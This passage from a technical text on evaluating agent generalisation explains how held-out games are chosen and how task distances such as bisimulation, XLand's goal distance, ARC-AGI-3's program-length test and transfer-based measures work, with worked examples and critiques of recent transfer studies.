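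A new title isn't necessarily a new kind of game. Valheim, which the first SIMA agent trained on, and ASKA are both survival games about Vikings, so an agent that has learned to gather wood and build a shelter in one may use much the same routine in the other. People have also written so much about Minecraft that Gemini very probably knew how to make a pickaxe before SIMA 2 ever played it. A held-out game is therefore new only relative to the experience the developer excluded it from.

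*AI GameStore* (2026) uses language models, with human help, to build new games modelled on popular titles from digital stores. The reasoning is that people design games for other people, so a wide selection should draw on a wide range of human abilities. Choosing games by popularity is more neutral than relying on a researcher's taste, and the new versions are easier to standardise than the originals. But popularity favours what people find entertaining, and few popular games involve tasks like double-checking an invoice, which are common in useful work.

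The four approaches choose their games for different reasons, and each choice leaves a different doubt:

| Test | Source of the games | Reason for choosing them | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand | a generator with 212 predicates | broad coverage of a space that the designers can describe | new games may combine familiar parts |
| ARC-AGI-3 | an in-house team of designers | the games require exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, with little outside knowledge | useful work usually involves language and knowledge |
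| SIMA 2 | commercial and generated 3D worlds | varied practice for agents that may later act in the physical world | a new title may belong to a familiar genre |
| AI GameStore | new games based on popular ones | people's own games draw on a wide range of human abilities | entertaining games may leave out dull but important work |

A developer of office agents could use the same method by training an agent on some applications, such as two calendars and a spreadsheet, and holding out an entire application, such as an invoicing system, for testing. The screen, mouse and style of instruction would be the same as those customers use. Some tasks should require results that no training application could produce, so that the agent can't succeed just by finding a familiar button with a new label.

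## Calculating a distance between two tasks

Most people would agree that two survival games about Vikings are more similar to each other than either is to an invoicing system. Judging similarity by eye is harder when the differences are subtle, and impossible when a generator produces hundreds of thousands of training tasks. A tester can instead calculate a *task distance*, a number meant to measure how different two tasks are. Researchers have proposed many such distances, and they can give conflicting results even for simple pairs of tasks.

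### What a task distance should do

*A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) defines a task distance as a heuristic function *d* that assigns a non-negative number to any two tasks. When two tasks are compared with a third, the one at the smaller distance counts as more similar to it. The distances only have to rank tasks by similarity, so a distance of 4 need not mean twice as much difference as a distance of 2.

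The function also doesn't have to be a metric in the mathematical sense. A metric must give the same distance in both directions, but transfer is often easier in one direction than the other. An agent that has mastered DoorKey can probably cross an empty room to a green square, but an agent trained in the empty room has never used a key.

An ordering of tasks is useful only if it reflects something the tester cares about. According to Visús and colleagues, a smaller distance should ideally go with more transfer, and the tester should be able to calculate it before or during the transfer experiment. These aims conflict because the surest way to learn how much transfers is to run the whole experiment, and by then the tester no longer needs a prediction. Visús and colleagues therefore distinguish distances based on agents' performance from distances based on the tasks' own states, actions, transitions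 and rewards. A more recent survey, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps this division and says that a comprehensive measure of similarity is difficult to find.

The three distances below can be calculated without a trained agent. They compare different parts of the tasks, which greatly affects the result. For example, one of the simplest measures in the taxonomy averages the squared difference in reward over all states and actions, so it gives a distance of zero between two levels with the same rewards, even if the floor is dry in one and slippery in the other.

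### Bisimulation distance

Bisimulation is a strict form of equivalence between situations. As *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains, two states are equivalent if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of equivalent states. The slightest difference in a probability breaks the equivalence. Ferns (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between the states of one task. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, study a version for states in two different tasks. For a state *s* in the first task and *s′* in the second, it is

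$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{ |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_1\big(T_1(\cdot|s,a),\, T_2(\cdot|s',a);\, d\big) \Big\}.$$

The parts of the formula are:

- |*R*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *R*<sub>2</sub>(*s′*, *a*)| is the difference in immediate reward when the agent takes action *a* in both states.
- *T*<sub>1</sub>(·|*s*, *a*) and *T*<sub>2</sub>(·|*s′*, *a*) are the probabilities of the next states after that action.
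- *W*<sub>1</sub> is the Wasserstein distance between these two sets of probabilities. It is the lowest cost of rearranging one into the other, where moving a probability *p* from state *u* to state *v* costs *p* × *d*(*u*, *v*).
- γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later differences.
- The maximum means that the action with the largest total difference sets the distance.

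The distance *d* appears on both sides of the formula because two states are far apart if they lead to states that are far apart. To calculate it, we set *d* to zero for every pair of states and apply the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

The smallest possible example has two tasks with one state and one action each. The first gives a reward of 1 on every step, the second gives 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. The rewards differ by 0.5, and each task always returns to its only state, so the formula becomes *d* = 0.5 + 0.9*d*, which gives *d* = 5. Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from *d* = 0, gives 0.5, then 0.95, then 1.355, and comes within 1% of 5 after 44 rounds.

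The distance of 5 is the difference in value between receiving a reward of 1 on every step and receiving 0.5 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total and the second is worth 5. Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

A second example uses the Wasserstein term. Suppose an agent's only action takes it from a starting square to a platform that gives a reward of 1 on every later step. In the second task the floor is slippery, so the agent reaches the platform with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls into a pit that gives no reward. The platforms in the two tasks are 0 apart, as are the pits, but a platform and a pit are 10 apart. To turn the first task's probabilities into the second's, we move a probability of 0.2 from platform to pit, so the Wasserstein distance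 is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The starting squares give no reward, so the distance between them is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Their values are 9 and 7.2, which also differ by 1.8.

### Why a recolouring has distance zero

If two DoorKey levels are identical except that one has a black floor and the other a purple floor, the distance between them is zero. In every pair of matching states, each action earns the same reward and leads to matching states, so no step of the calculation adds anything to its starting value of zero. The colour affects only what the agent observes, and the observation function φ doesn't appear in the formula.

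An agent that works from images may still fail. In the KAGE-Bench experiments described earlier, changing the background from black to purple cut the success rate by 92%. Another theorem by Tao and colleagues helps explain how both results can be right. It limits how much reward an agent loses when it carries a policy from one task to another:

$$\text{loss in task 2} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s'} d\big(f(s'),s'\big) + \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\text{loss in task 1}).$$

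Here, a loss is the largest shortfall from the best possible value in any state, and *f* maps each state of the second task to a state of the first. The agent uses *f* to look up what it would have done in the first task. If its policy for the first task is perfect and the distance is zero, it loses nothing in the second. But the theorem assumes that *f* is given, and an agent that receives only pixels has to recognise for itself that a purple-floored room matches a black-floored one. If its network can't do so, the guarantee doesn't apply.

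The distance can also be large when the agent has nothing new to learn. In the one-state example, the distance is 5, but an agent moving from the first task to the second keeps taking the same action and loses nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first term of the bound is 20 times the distance. The bound is therefore true but useless here, because it allows a loss of 100 in a task whose total value is only 5.

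Some variants of the formula fix specific problems. The original takes a maximum over actions, so an action that no competent agent would take can determine the whole distance. An on-policy version, which Tao and colleagues also analyse, avoids this by averaging over the actions a given policy takes. The lax version pairs each action with the most similar action in the other task, so it can compare tasks with different controls. However, it also gives a distance of zero if the tester swaps "turn left" and "turn right" in DoorKey, even though an agent that had learned the old controls would turn the wrong way every time. The original formula has the same weakness with changes of colour.

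A tester who needs to detect a change of appearance can instead measure distance inside the agent's network. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot learns tasks such as inserting a USB plug, and a separate network predicts whether its actions are safe. The test adds distracting objects and varies the cable without changing the objective. The paper measures how far the separate network's internal features are from those in training, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Ordinary runs averaged about 1.2, and the changed runs exceeded 8.5. The distance reflects how unfamiliar the images are to one network, so another network could give a different distance for the same two tasks.

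### From distances between states to one number

Bisimulation gives a distance for every pair of states, but a tester usually wants one number for the two tasks. Averaging over all pairs can give a task a nonzero distance from itself. In the task with the dry floor, for example, the starting square is 1 from the platform and 9 from the pit, and the platform is 10 from the pit. Averaged over all nine pairs, including each state paired with itself, the task's distance from itself would be about 4.4.

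The Hausdorff distance avoids this. For each state in either task, we find the distance to the closest state in the other task, then take the largest of these distances. A task is at distance zero from itself, and the tasks with dry and slippery floors are 1.8 apart. However, one strange state can determine the result even if the agent almost never visits it. The Kantorovich (or Wasserstein) distance instead spreads weight over the states of each task and matches the weights so that the total weighted distance is as small as possible. The tester has to choose the weights. In *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Ewulum and colleagues (2022) found little correlation between such distances and transfer in their grid worlds.

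The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of states. Two tasks with 1,000 states each have a million pairs of states, and every round requires a small optimisation for each pair and each action. Estimating the transition probabilities can also take many samples. Tao and colleagues give a formula for the number that guarantees a given accuracy. For tasks with 20 states, rewards that differ by at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, distances can't exceed 10, and guaranteeing an error below 1 with 95% confidence takes about 6 million samples of each action in each state. Fewer samples may well be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case.

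*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) introduced two ways to approximate the distance between states in tasks without randomness. One uses samples and converges to the true distance, and the other trains a model to estimate distances even when states are continuous. These methods make larger tasks feasible, but a tester who uses a learned estimate also has to check its accuracy.

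### XLand's goal distance

In XLand, the designers know exactly which conditions earn reward, so they can compare goals without looking at the states one by one. A goal combines simple predicates, such as "I am near the purple sphere". A *predicate state* specifies whether each predicate is true or false. Stooke and colleagues define the distance between two goals as the share of possible predicate states in which only one of them gives a reward.

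Let *A* mean "I am near the purple sphere" and *B* mean "I am near the yellow sphere". If each can be true or false independently of the other, there are four predicate states: neither, only *A*, only *B*, and both. The distances between some simple goals are:

| First goal | Second goal | States where the rewards differ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | *A* and *B* | only *A* | 0.25 |
| *A* | *B* | only *A*; only *B* | 0.5 |
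| *A* | not *A* | all four | 1 |

The goals *A* and *B* differ only in a colour, yet the distance between them is twice the distance between *A* and the combined goal "*A* and *B*". Most people would probably judge *A* to be closer to *B* than to the combined goal. An agent that can find a purple sphere can usually find a yellow one, but to stand near both, it may have to carry one sphere to the other.

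Suppose the tester also swaps the colours of the two spheres in the world. The new task then differs from the old one only in colour, so the bisimulation distance between them is 0, while the goal distance is still 0.5. Stooke and colleagues expect colours to have a negligible effect on how hard a task is, and they treat recoloured games as duplicates when they hold out test games. A tester could make the goal distance ignore such swaps by calculating it for every consistent recolouring of one goal and keeping the smallest result. With three colours for each of three shapes, there are only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 recolourings.

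A less obvious problem is that demanding goals always look similar. Take two goals that each require three predicates, with none in common. If all six predicates are independent, each goal gives a reward in one eighth of the predicate states. The two rewards differ in 2 × 1/8 × 7/8 ≈ 0.22 of the states, so these unrelated goals count as closer together than *A* and "*A* and *B*". They agree in most states only because both rarely give a reward. It would help to divide the number of states in which the rewards differ by the number in which at least one goal gives a reward. The unrelated goals would then be about 0.93 apart, and *A* would be 0.5 from "*A* and *B*". *A* and *B* would be 0.67 apart, so this version would still need the correction for colours.

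Stooke and colleagues calculate the goal distance between two games by averaging it over the players. For example, hide and seek differs from a cooperative game in which the hider wants the seeker to see it. The seeker's goal is the same in both games and the hider's goal is reversed, so the distance is (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. This is reasonable because the seeker faces a hider that behaves very differently.

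The game distance doesn't include the layout of the world, which Stooke and colleagues measure separately. One measure takes the difference in height between the two worlds at each tile, squares these differences, adds them up and takes the square root. One level of height counts as 0.2. Raising a single tile in a narrow corridor by one level may block the way, but it gives a distance of only 0.2. If all 81 tiles of a nine-by-nine world are raised by one level, the distance is 1.8, although every route stays the same. Stooke and colleagues therefore also compare the lengths of the shortest paths between tiles, which change when the corridor is blocked but not when the whole floor is raised.

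### ARC-AGI-3's program-length test

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no common list of predicates, so their designers compared programs that solve them. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, two games are probably too alike if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the combined length of two separate programs, one for each game. The idea is that a solver has to contain whatever matters about a game, so a joint solver for two similar games should be able to reuse much of its code.

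The threshold is stricter than it sounds. The following derivation goes beyond the paper's own description. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that solves game *x*, *K*(*y*) the same for game *y*, and *K*(*x*, *y*) the length of the shortest program that solves both. The test rejects the pair if

$$K(x,y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(K(x)+K(y)\big).$$

But a program that solves both games also solves each one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solver for either. The larger of two numbers is also never below their average. Therefore

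$$K(x,y) \ge \max\{K(x),K(y)\} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(K(x)+K(y)\big).$$

Both conditions can hold only if all these quantities are equal. The shortest program that solves both games is then no longer than the shortest solver for either one, so the test rejects two games only if the same program is a shortest solver for each.

Some made-up lengths show how much similarity this allows. They leave out the few lines a joint program may need to tell the games apart:

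| Shortest solvers | Lines in common | Shortest joint program | Saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 lines | 0 | 200 lines | 0% | distinct |
| 100 and 100 lines | 90 | 110 lines | 45% | distinct |
| 100 and 60 lines | 60 | 100 lines | 37.5% | distinct |
| 100 and 100 lines | 100 | 100 lines | 50% | too alike |

The games in the second row have nine tenths of their solutions in common and still pass. The pair in the third row also passes, even though anyone who can solve the longer game already has everything needed for the shorter one. With shortest programs, the test therefore catches only near duplicates. The largest possible saving is 50%, so a designer who wants to catch partial overlap needs a lower threshold, or can report the saving itself as a graded measure of similarity. For two solvers of equal length, a threshold of 25% would reject any pair with at least half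 of their code in common.

The designers' actual test is looser than this because nobody works with shortest programs. There is no general method for finding them, and the solvers people write contain unnecessary code. Suppose the shortest solvers for two tasks have 100 lines each, but the written ones have 130. The test then rejects the pair if the joint program fits into 130 lines, half the total length of the written solvers. The shortest possible joint program has 200 lines minus the lines in common, so if somebody writes that program, the test rejects any pair with 70 or more lines in common. It therefore catches much more partial overlap than the derivation allows, but the threshold depends on how much unnecessary code the separate solvers contain. Unnecessary code in the joint program has the opposite effect and can hide a real similarity.

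The result also depends on what counts as a solver. If a solver may try moves until something works, one short search routine could solve two games with different rules, and the test would reject them as too similar. If a solver may store a fixed list of winning moves, two sets of levels for the same game could need different lists and pass as distinct. To avoid both problems, a designer could require each solver to solve new levels of its game in about as many actions as a person needs.

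Even a perfect version of this test compares the games only with one another. That keeps a collection from repeating the same game, but an agent may have trained on similar tasks elsewhere. To measure how new a game is to an agent, a tester has to compare the game with the agent's training tasks.

### Distance to a whole training set

An agent usually trains on many tasks, so the tester has to combine many distances into one. The simplest choice is the distance to the nearest training task. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with short descriptions of each task. In a warehouse game, for example, the description consists of the number of shelves and the number of agents. The researchers scale each entry to run from 0 to 1 and take the straight-line distance to the closest training task:

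$$\text{PCE}(z_{\text{test}}) = \min_i \lVert \hat z_i - \hat z_{\text{test}} \rVert_2.$$

This distance is called the proxy coverage error. It takes little computation and is easy to understand, but it compares only what the description contains, so two warehouses with the same counts but different layouts are at distance 0.

The distance also depends on the scaling, because the range from 0 to 1 covers the training and test tasks together. For example, if an agent trains on rooms 5 to 10 squares wide and the only test room is 12 wide, the full range is 7 squares and the test room is 2/7 ≈ 0.29 from the nearest training room. Adding a test room 25 squares wide increases the range to 20 squares and reduces that distance to 0.1, although the original test room and the training are unchanged. Scaling by the training range alone prevents added test tasks from changing the distances of existing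 ones.

Averaging the distance to all the training tasks can hide an obvious match. Suppose half of them ask a robot to run at a speed of 1 and the other half at a speed of 3. The average distance is 1 for a test at speed 1, which the robot has practised, and also 1 for a test at speed 2, which it hasn't. The distance to the nearest training task is 0 for the first test and 1 for the second. But the nearest task may be one that the agent met only once in a million episodes. A compromise is to use the distance to the *k* nearest training examples, as *DistAL* (2026) does for single camera images rather than whole tasks.

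Another approach is to check whether the test task lies outside the range covered in training. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on target speeds from 1.1 to 3.0 and tests them on speeds from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 3.6 to 4.0, which leaves a gap of 0.6 on either side. In another set of tasks, agents train on directions in the rear half of a circle and are tested on the quarter that faces straight ahead. The paper describes the test directions as roughly opposite to the training ones, which is true of the middle of the training arc, but some test directions are only a little over 45 degrees from its edge. The tester also has to measure the distance between directions around the circle, because 1 degree and 359 degrees are only 2 degrees apart.

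Nearest distance and range give different information. In the earlier example with friction and gravity, one factor varied from 0.5 to 1 in training while the other stayed at 1. For four test tasks, the two measures give:

| Friction | Gravity | Distance to the nearest training task | Both values in the trained range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
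| 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.51 | no |

The first two tasks are equally close to training, but only the second requires extrapolation. The third task stays within both ranges and is almost as far from training as the fourth. A tester should therefore report both measures for each test task, as well as the average over the test set, because an average can hide a few near copies of training tasks.

For XLand, reporting the distance from each test game to its nearest training game would have been more informative than guaranteeing that no test game exactly matched a training game. It would have shown how many test games were within a distance of, say, 0.05 of a training game. Comparing the games from 1,678 test pairs with about 700,000 training games takes at most about 1.2 billion comparisons, each involving only a few predicates.

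A tester can also compare the whole distribution of training tasks with the whole distribution of test tasks. Moeini and colleagues use the total variation distance for their layouts of obstacles. It is half the sum, over all layouts *O*, of the difference in probability:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_O |P_{\text{train}}(O) - P_{\text{test}}(O)|.$$

The total variation distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if no layout can appear in both. It can be 1 even when the test tasks are close to the training tasks. In the earlier chessboard example, with training goals on black squares and test goals on white ones, it is 1 although every test goal is one step from a training goal. The Wasserstein distance reflects this closeness if it weights the probability moved from one task to another by the distance between those tasks. If the goals are equally likely, the Wasserstein distance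 in this example is one step, because each black square can be paired with a white neighbour.

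## Whether task distances predict how agents transfer

Testers calculate task distances hoping to predict how agents transfer, with good results on tasks near the training tasks and bad results on distant ones. To check this, researchers have to train agents on some tasks, test them on others and compare the results with the distances. Some skip the calculation and use the transfer results as the distances.

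### Distances defined by transfer

Visús and colleagues use the term "reuse gain" for how much experience of one task improves learning of another. Researchers can measure it by comparing the experienced agent with a beginner on starting score, time taken to stop improving, or final score. These measures can conflict. An agent that has learned DoorKey might start a related game far ahead of a beginner but finish with the same score, so DoorKey would look close to that game if judged by starting score and no help if judged by final score.

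For a zero-shot test, a simple version compares the agent with a specialist. If π<sub>A</sub> trained on task A and π<sub>B</sub> trained on task B, the distance from A to B is

$$D(A \to B) = \frac{J(\pi_B, B) - J(\pi_A, B)}{J(\pi_B, B)}.$$

The distance is 0 if training on A prepares an agent for B as well as training on B does, and 1 if an agent trained on A earns nothing on B. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to the training and test questions of ordinary benchmarks. They used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, and the model then answered 74.04% of the test questions correctly. A copy trained on the test questions scored 74.00%, so for this model and method the distance between the two sets was practically zero.

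Language models can often do part of task B before they train on task A, so a tester may prefer to compare the score on B before and after that training. The change measures how much training on A improved or damaged an ability the model already had. The formula with the specialist measures how far the agent still is from mastering B.

### When the distance proves nothing

Suppose the dishwasher firm's robot succeeds at 30% of jobs in customers' kitchens, where specialists succeed at 90%. The transfer distance is 0.67. The firm cannot explain the robot's failure by saying that the kitchens were far from its training flats, since "far" only means that the robot failed. The firm also could never show that its robot works well in distant kitchens, because any kitchen where the robot did well would count as near.

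The firm can avoid this circularity by measuring distances with an independent reference agent. It could train an older type of robot in the same flats, measure its losses in each kitchen, and fix the distances before testing the new robot. If the older robot lost two thirds of the specialists' success rate and the new one loses a tenth, the firm has learned something that the distances didn't already guarantee. It should use several reference robots, in case one has a peculiar weakness. They also have to differ from the new robot in the components that affect performance. If they all share its vision system, and that system can't detect glass, a kitchen full of glass jugs will be "far" for every one of them, and the distance will again partly describe the robot under test.

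Using reference agents takes time and computation, because somebody has to run at least part of the transfer experiment. The delay matters less to a tester who only wants to describe a set of test tasks than to one who needs a prediction beforehand.

A calculated distance can predict transfer well when little changes between tasks. Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, consider only tasks with the same states and actions. In their introductory example, an agent learns to reach a goal in a building with four rooms, then moves to two versions with slightly different doorways and a more distant goal. The old policy helped in both, and more in the one that was more like the original. They also calculate similarity from the tasks' rewards and transitions, and report that it closely matches the transfer they measured.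 But an agent in such tasks keeps the same body, controls and kind of observation, so the calculation leaves out very little that could affect transfer.

### Training on one text environment at a time

The tasks differed much more in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta. They trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on one of four text environments at a time and tested it on the other three. In ALFWorld, the agent does household jobs, and in ScienceWorld, or SciWorld, it does laboratory jobs. In WebShop, it looks for a product that matches a customer's request. In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target square without getting it stuck.

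The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, and reinforcement learning alone didn't change that. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on recorded runs first. Most were an expert's runs in SciWorld, and a smaller number were a model's runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. Each agent started from this fine-tuned model and trained for 150 steps. The success rates below, in per cent, are averages over three random seeds and the last four saved versions of each agent. The scores on the training environments are the starting scores plus the reported gains.

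| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of them (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every agent improved greatly on its own environment, but all twelve scores on other environments were lower than the starting model's. Some of these drops are only about 2 points, and the averages have no margins of error, so the smallest drops may be due to chance.

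### Transfer in one direction and the other

Training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0, a loss of 44%, while training on SciWorld lowered the ALFWorld score from 21.9 to 19.8, a loss of 10%. A symmetric distance gives the pair a single value, so it can't represent both results.

The difference is partly because the ALFWorld agent had learned more. In 150 steps, it gained 60.6 points on its own environment, while the SciWorld agent gained 20.2 on its own. Liu and colleagues also trained the SciWorld agent for 240 steps, which raised its gain to 41.8 points. Its score on ALFWorld then fell to 16.9, a loss of 23%. This is still about half of the ALFWorld agent's loss on SciWorld, but the difference is much smaller than it first appeared.

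The formula with the specialist gives nearly equal distances in the two directions. After 150 steps, the distance is (38.2 − 10.0) ÷ 38.2 = 0.74 from ALFWorld to SciWorld, and (82.5 − 19.8) ÷ 82.5 = 0.76 from SciWorld to ALFWorld. Training on ALFWorld harmed the model's existing performance in SciWorld far more than training on SciWorld harmed its existing performance in ALFWorld, yet each agent ended up about equally far from a specialist in the other's environment. A report that calls transfer asymmetric should specify whether it measured the change in the model's existing performance or the distance from a specialist.

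Differences in difficulty can also be mistaken for asymmetric transfer. Chen and colleagues sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. The 7B model trained on the hardest level scored 94.5% on the easiest, and the one trained on the easiest scored 52.0% on the hardest. They conclude that skill transfers more readily from harder problems to easier ones than the reverse. But the gap was already there before this training, when the model scored 95.5% on the easiest level and 52.0% on the hardest. Training on the hardest problems lowered its score on the easiest by one point, and training on the easiest left its score on the hardest unchanged.

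### What might explain the damage

The agent trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, scored 13.0 in SciWorld, while the agent trained on ALFWorld scored 10.0, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving objects around rooms. Liu and colleagues describe this as stronger generalisation from Sokoban. Since the starting model scored 18.0, it would be more exact to say that training on Sokoban lowered the score less.

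Even this advantage depends on how long the agents train. After 300 steps, the Sokoban agent had gained 68.4 points on its own puzzles, somewhat more than the ALFWorld agent had gained on household jobs. Its score in SciWorld had dropped to 9.7, but it still led the ALFWorld agent in WebShop, 36.9 to 30.5.

The paper attributes the overall pattern to two properties of the training environment. The first is how much information each observation contains, measured in characters. The second is how hard planning is, measured by the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps. Sokoban and SciWorld score fairly high on both. WebShop has long observations but shorter attempts, and ALFWorld has short observations.

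Four environments are too few to establish that an environment's observation length or attempt length predicts how well its agent transfers. From the paper's figures, the rank correlation with how well the agent held up elsewhere is 0.4 for observation length and 0.6 for attempt length. An unrelated property would have a correlation of 0.6 or more by chance about 21% of the time (5 of the 24 possible orderings). Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

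In a follow-up experiment, they added irrelevant text to the observations during training, such as advertisements in WebShop or extra crockery in ALFWorld. Agents trained this way from the warmed-up model did 7.0% better on the other environments combined after training on ALFWorld, 33.4% better after WebShop and 5.7% better after Sokoban. This is better evidence than the correlations because the tasks stayed the same. But if longer observations caused the improvement, ALFWorld should have gained the most, since its observations are about half as long as the others', and WebShop gained far more. The agents may have benefited from practice at ignoring irrelevant material, regardless of the observations' length.

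### Distance between texts

Chen and colleagues measured similarity between texts directly. They collected 44,785 problems and used a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They grouped the problems into three clusters and trained models on the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one cluster. Then they sorted the remaining 42,785 by their distance from the centre of this training set, divided them into five equal groups and drew 80 test problems from each. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model before training:

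| Model | Closest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

For both models, the benefit of training shrank steadily with distance and became a loss in the farthest group. The steady decline is more convincing than the loss. Each problem is worth 1.25 points, so after training the smaller model solved three fewer problems in that group and the larger model two fewer. If training changed the outcome on ten of the 80 problems at random, a net change of three in either direction would not be unusual. If the order of the five groups were random, a perfect decline would have only a 1 in 120 chance of occurring. The two models are not fully independent evidence because they shared a training set and test problems.

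The result also comes from one encoder and one training set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another encoder could draw the boundaries differently.

### Why text similarity seems to work in one study and fail in the other

Only one of the studies measured text similarity, so they conflict less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues state that text similarity is not a main factor, but they did not measure it for their four environments. Their main example is that training on Sokoban hurt performance on SciWorld less than training on ALFWorld did, but this was no longer true once the Sokoban agent had trained for longer.

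The tasks also differ in how much their wording reveals. In the study by Chen and colleagues, every task is a question that needs one answer, and the model earns its reward by answering correctly. Questions with similar wording will often need similar methods, so the text is a reasonable guide to the work. In interactive environments, tasks with similar descriptions can have different rules. ALFWorld gives the agent a list of complete actions to choose from, such as going to a particular drawer. SciWorld gives it patterns, such as moving one object to another, and a separate list of objects to fill them in. An agent that learned in ALFWorld to copy an entry from the list would produce an invalid action in SciWorld.

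Similar wording might even make the damage worse, because an agent is more likely to apply what it learned in household tasks to a laboratory than to a grid puzzle. This is speculation, since neither study tested it. One way to check would be to count the invalid actions that the ALFWorld and Sokoban agents attempt in SciWorld. Running the sentence encoder on observations from all four environments would also show whether ALFWorld and SciWorld are as close in text as they seem to a human reader.

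For now, text distance looks useful for sorting tasks that share a format, such as mathematics questions or customer requests handled with the same tools. There is little reason to trust it for comparing environments with different actions and rules.

### How more training tasks change what an agent can reach

All these experiments measured the distance from a single environment or a narrow set of problems. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which supplied the proxy coverage error described earlier, examines what happens as the training set becomes more varied. Its teams of agents learn from recorded episodes, without acting in the environment during training. The researchers compared teams trained on one task with teams trained on several, using the same held-out tasks for both:

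| Environment | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Test score compared with training on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE, warehouse robots | up to 8, with 2 to 8 robots | 12, with 16 or 32 robots | 5.4 times |
| SMAX, simplified battles | up to 5, with 3 to 10 allies | 7, with 4 to 13 allies | 3.2 times |
| Connector, laying paths that must not block each other | up to 10, on grids 12 to 39 squares wide | 11, on grids 42 to 72 squares wide | 2.9 times |
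| LBF, gathering food together | up to 5, with 2 to 5 agents | 4, with 3 to 8 agents | 1.3 times |

The last column averages three learning algorithms. One of them got worse on LBF as the number of tasks grew, but scores generally rose. More recordings of the same tasks did not have this effect. In RWARE, five times as many recorded runs raised scores on the training tasks but left scores on the held-out tasks roughly level.

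The paper supports these findings with a theorem. Let *d* be a distance between tasks, and suppose that no policy's return changes by more than *L* × *d* when it moves from one task to another. If the agent falls short of the best possible return by at most ε on each training task, then

$$\text{shortfall on the test task} \le \varepsilon + 2L \min_i d(z_i, z_{\text{test}}),$$

where the *z<sub>i</sub>* are the training tasks. The factor of 2 covers two possible changes on the way from the nearest training task to the test task. The agent's own return may fall by *L* × *d*, and the best achievable return may rise by as much.

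The bound formalises the hope that task distances predict transfer, but it depends on the assumption about *L*. The paper notes that this assumption may fail when tasks differ abruptly, such as when one wall blocks the only route. The distance is also symmetric, so the bound is the same in both directions even when agents transfer better in one direction than the other.

The distance to the nearest training task also doesn't capture all of the benefit of variety. If the training set already includes a warehouse with eight robots, adding one of the same size with two robots can't bring the set closer to a warehouse with 32. But it can show the agent that the number of robots varies, which may help it cope with numbers it has never met. Test scores with 16 and 32 robots rose even though no training warehouse had more than eight.

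The researchers also plot proxy coverage, which is 1 minus the distance to the nearest training task, and it rises in every environment as they add tasks. This can't count as confirmation, because a larger set never has a more distant nearest member. A better check is whether coverage rises most where scores improve most, and it doesn't. It rose steeply in LBF, where scores improved by a factor of only 1.3, and levelled off early in Connector, where they nearly tripled. (Ratios do favour environments in which agents trained on one task score close to zero.)

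### The same tasks at different distances

The distance between two tasks depends partly on what the agent can perceive. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama the Sokoban puzzles as a grid of symbols, and reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve its performance. When they listed the coordinates of each wall, box and target instead, the model learned. The moves, rules and rewards were identical, so a bisimulation distance between the two versions would be zero. But skill at one version would be of little use to an agent that can't read the other.

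Prior knowledge can reverse the direction in which transfer is easier. Besides the warmed-up model, the researchers used an earlier starting model whose only extra preparation was 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. For WebShop and Sokoban, the success rates before and after training on the other environment were:

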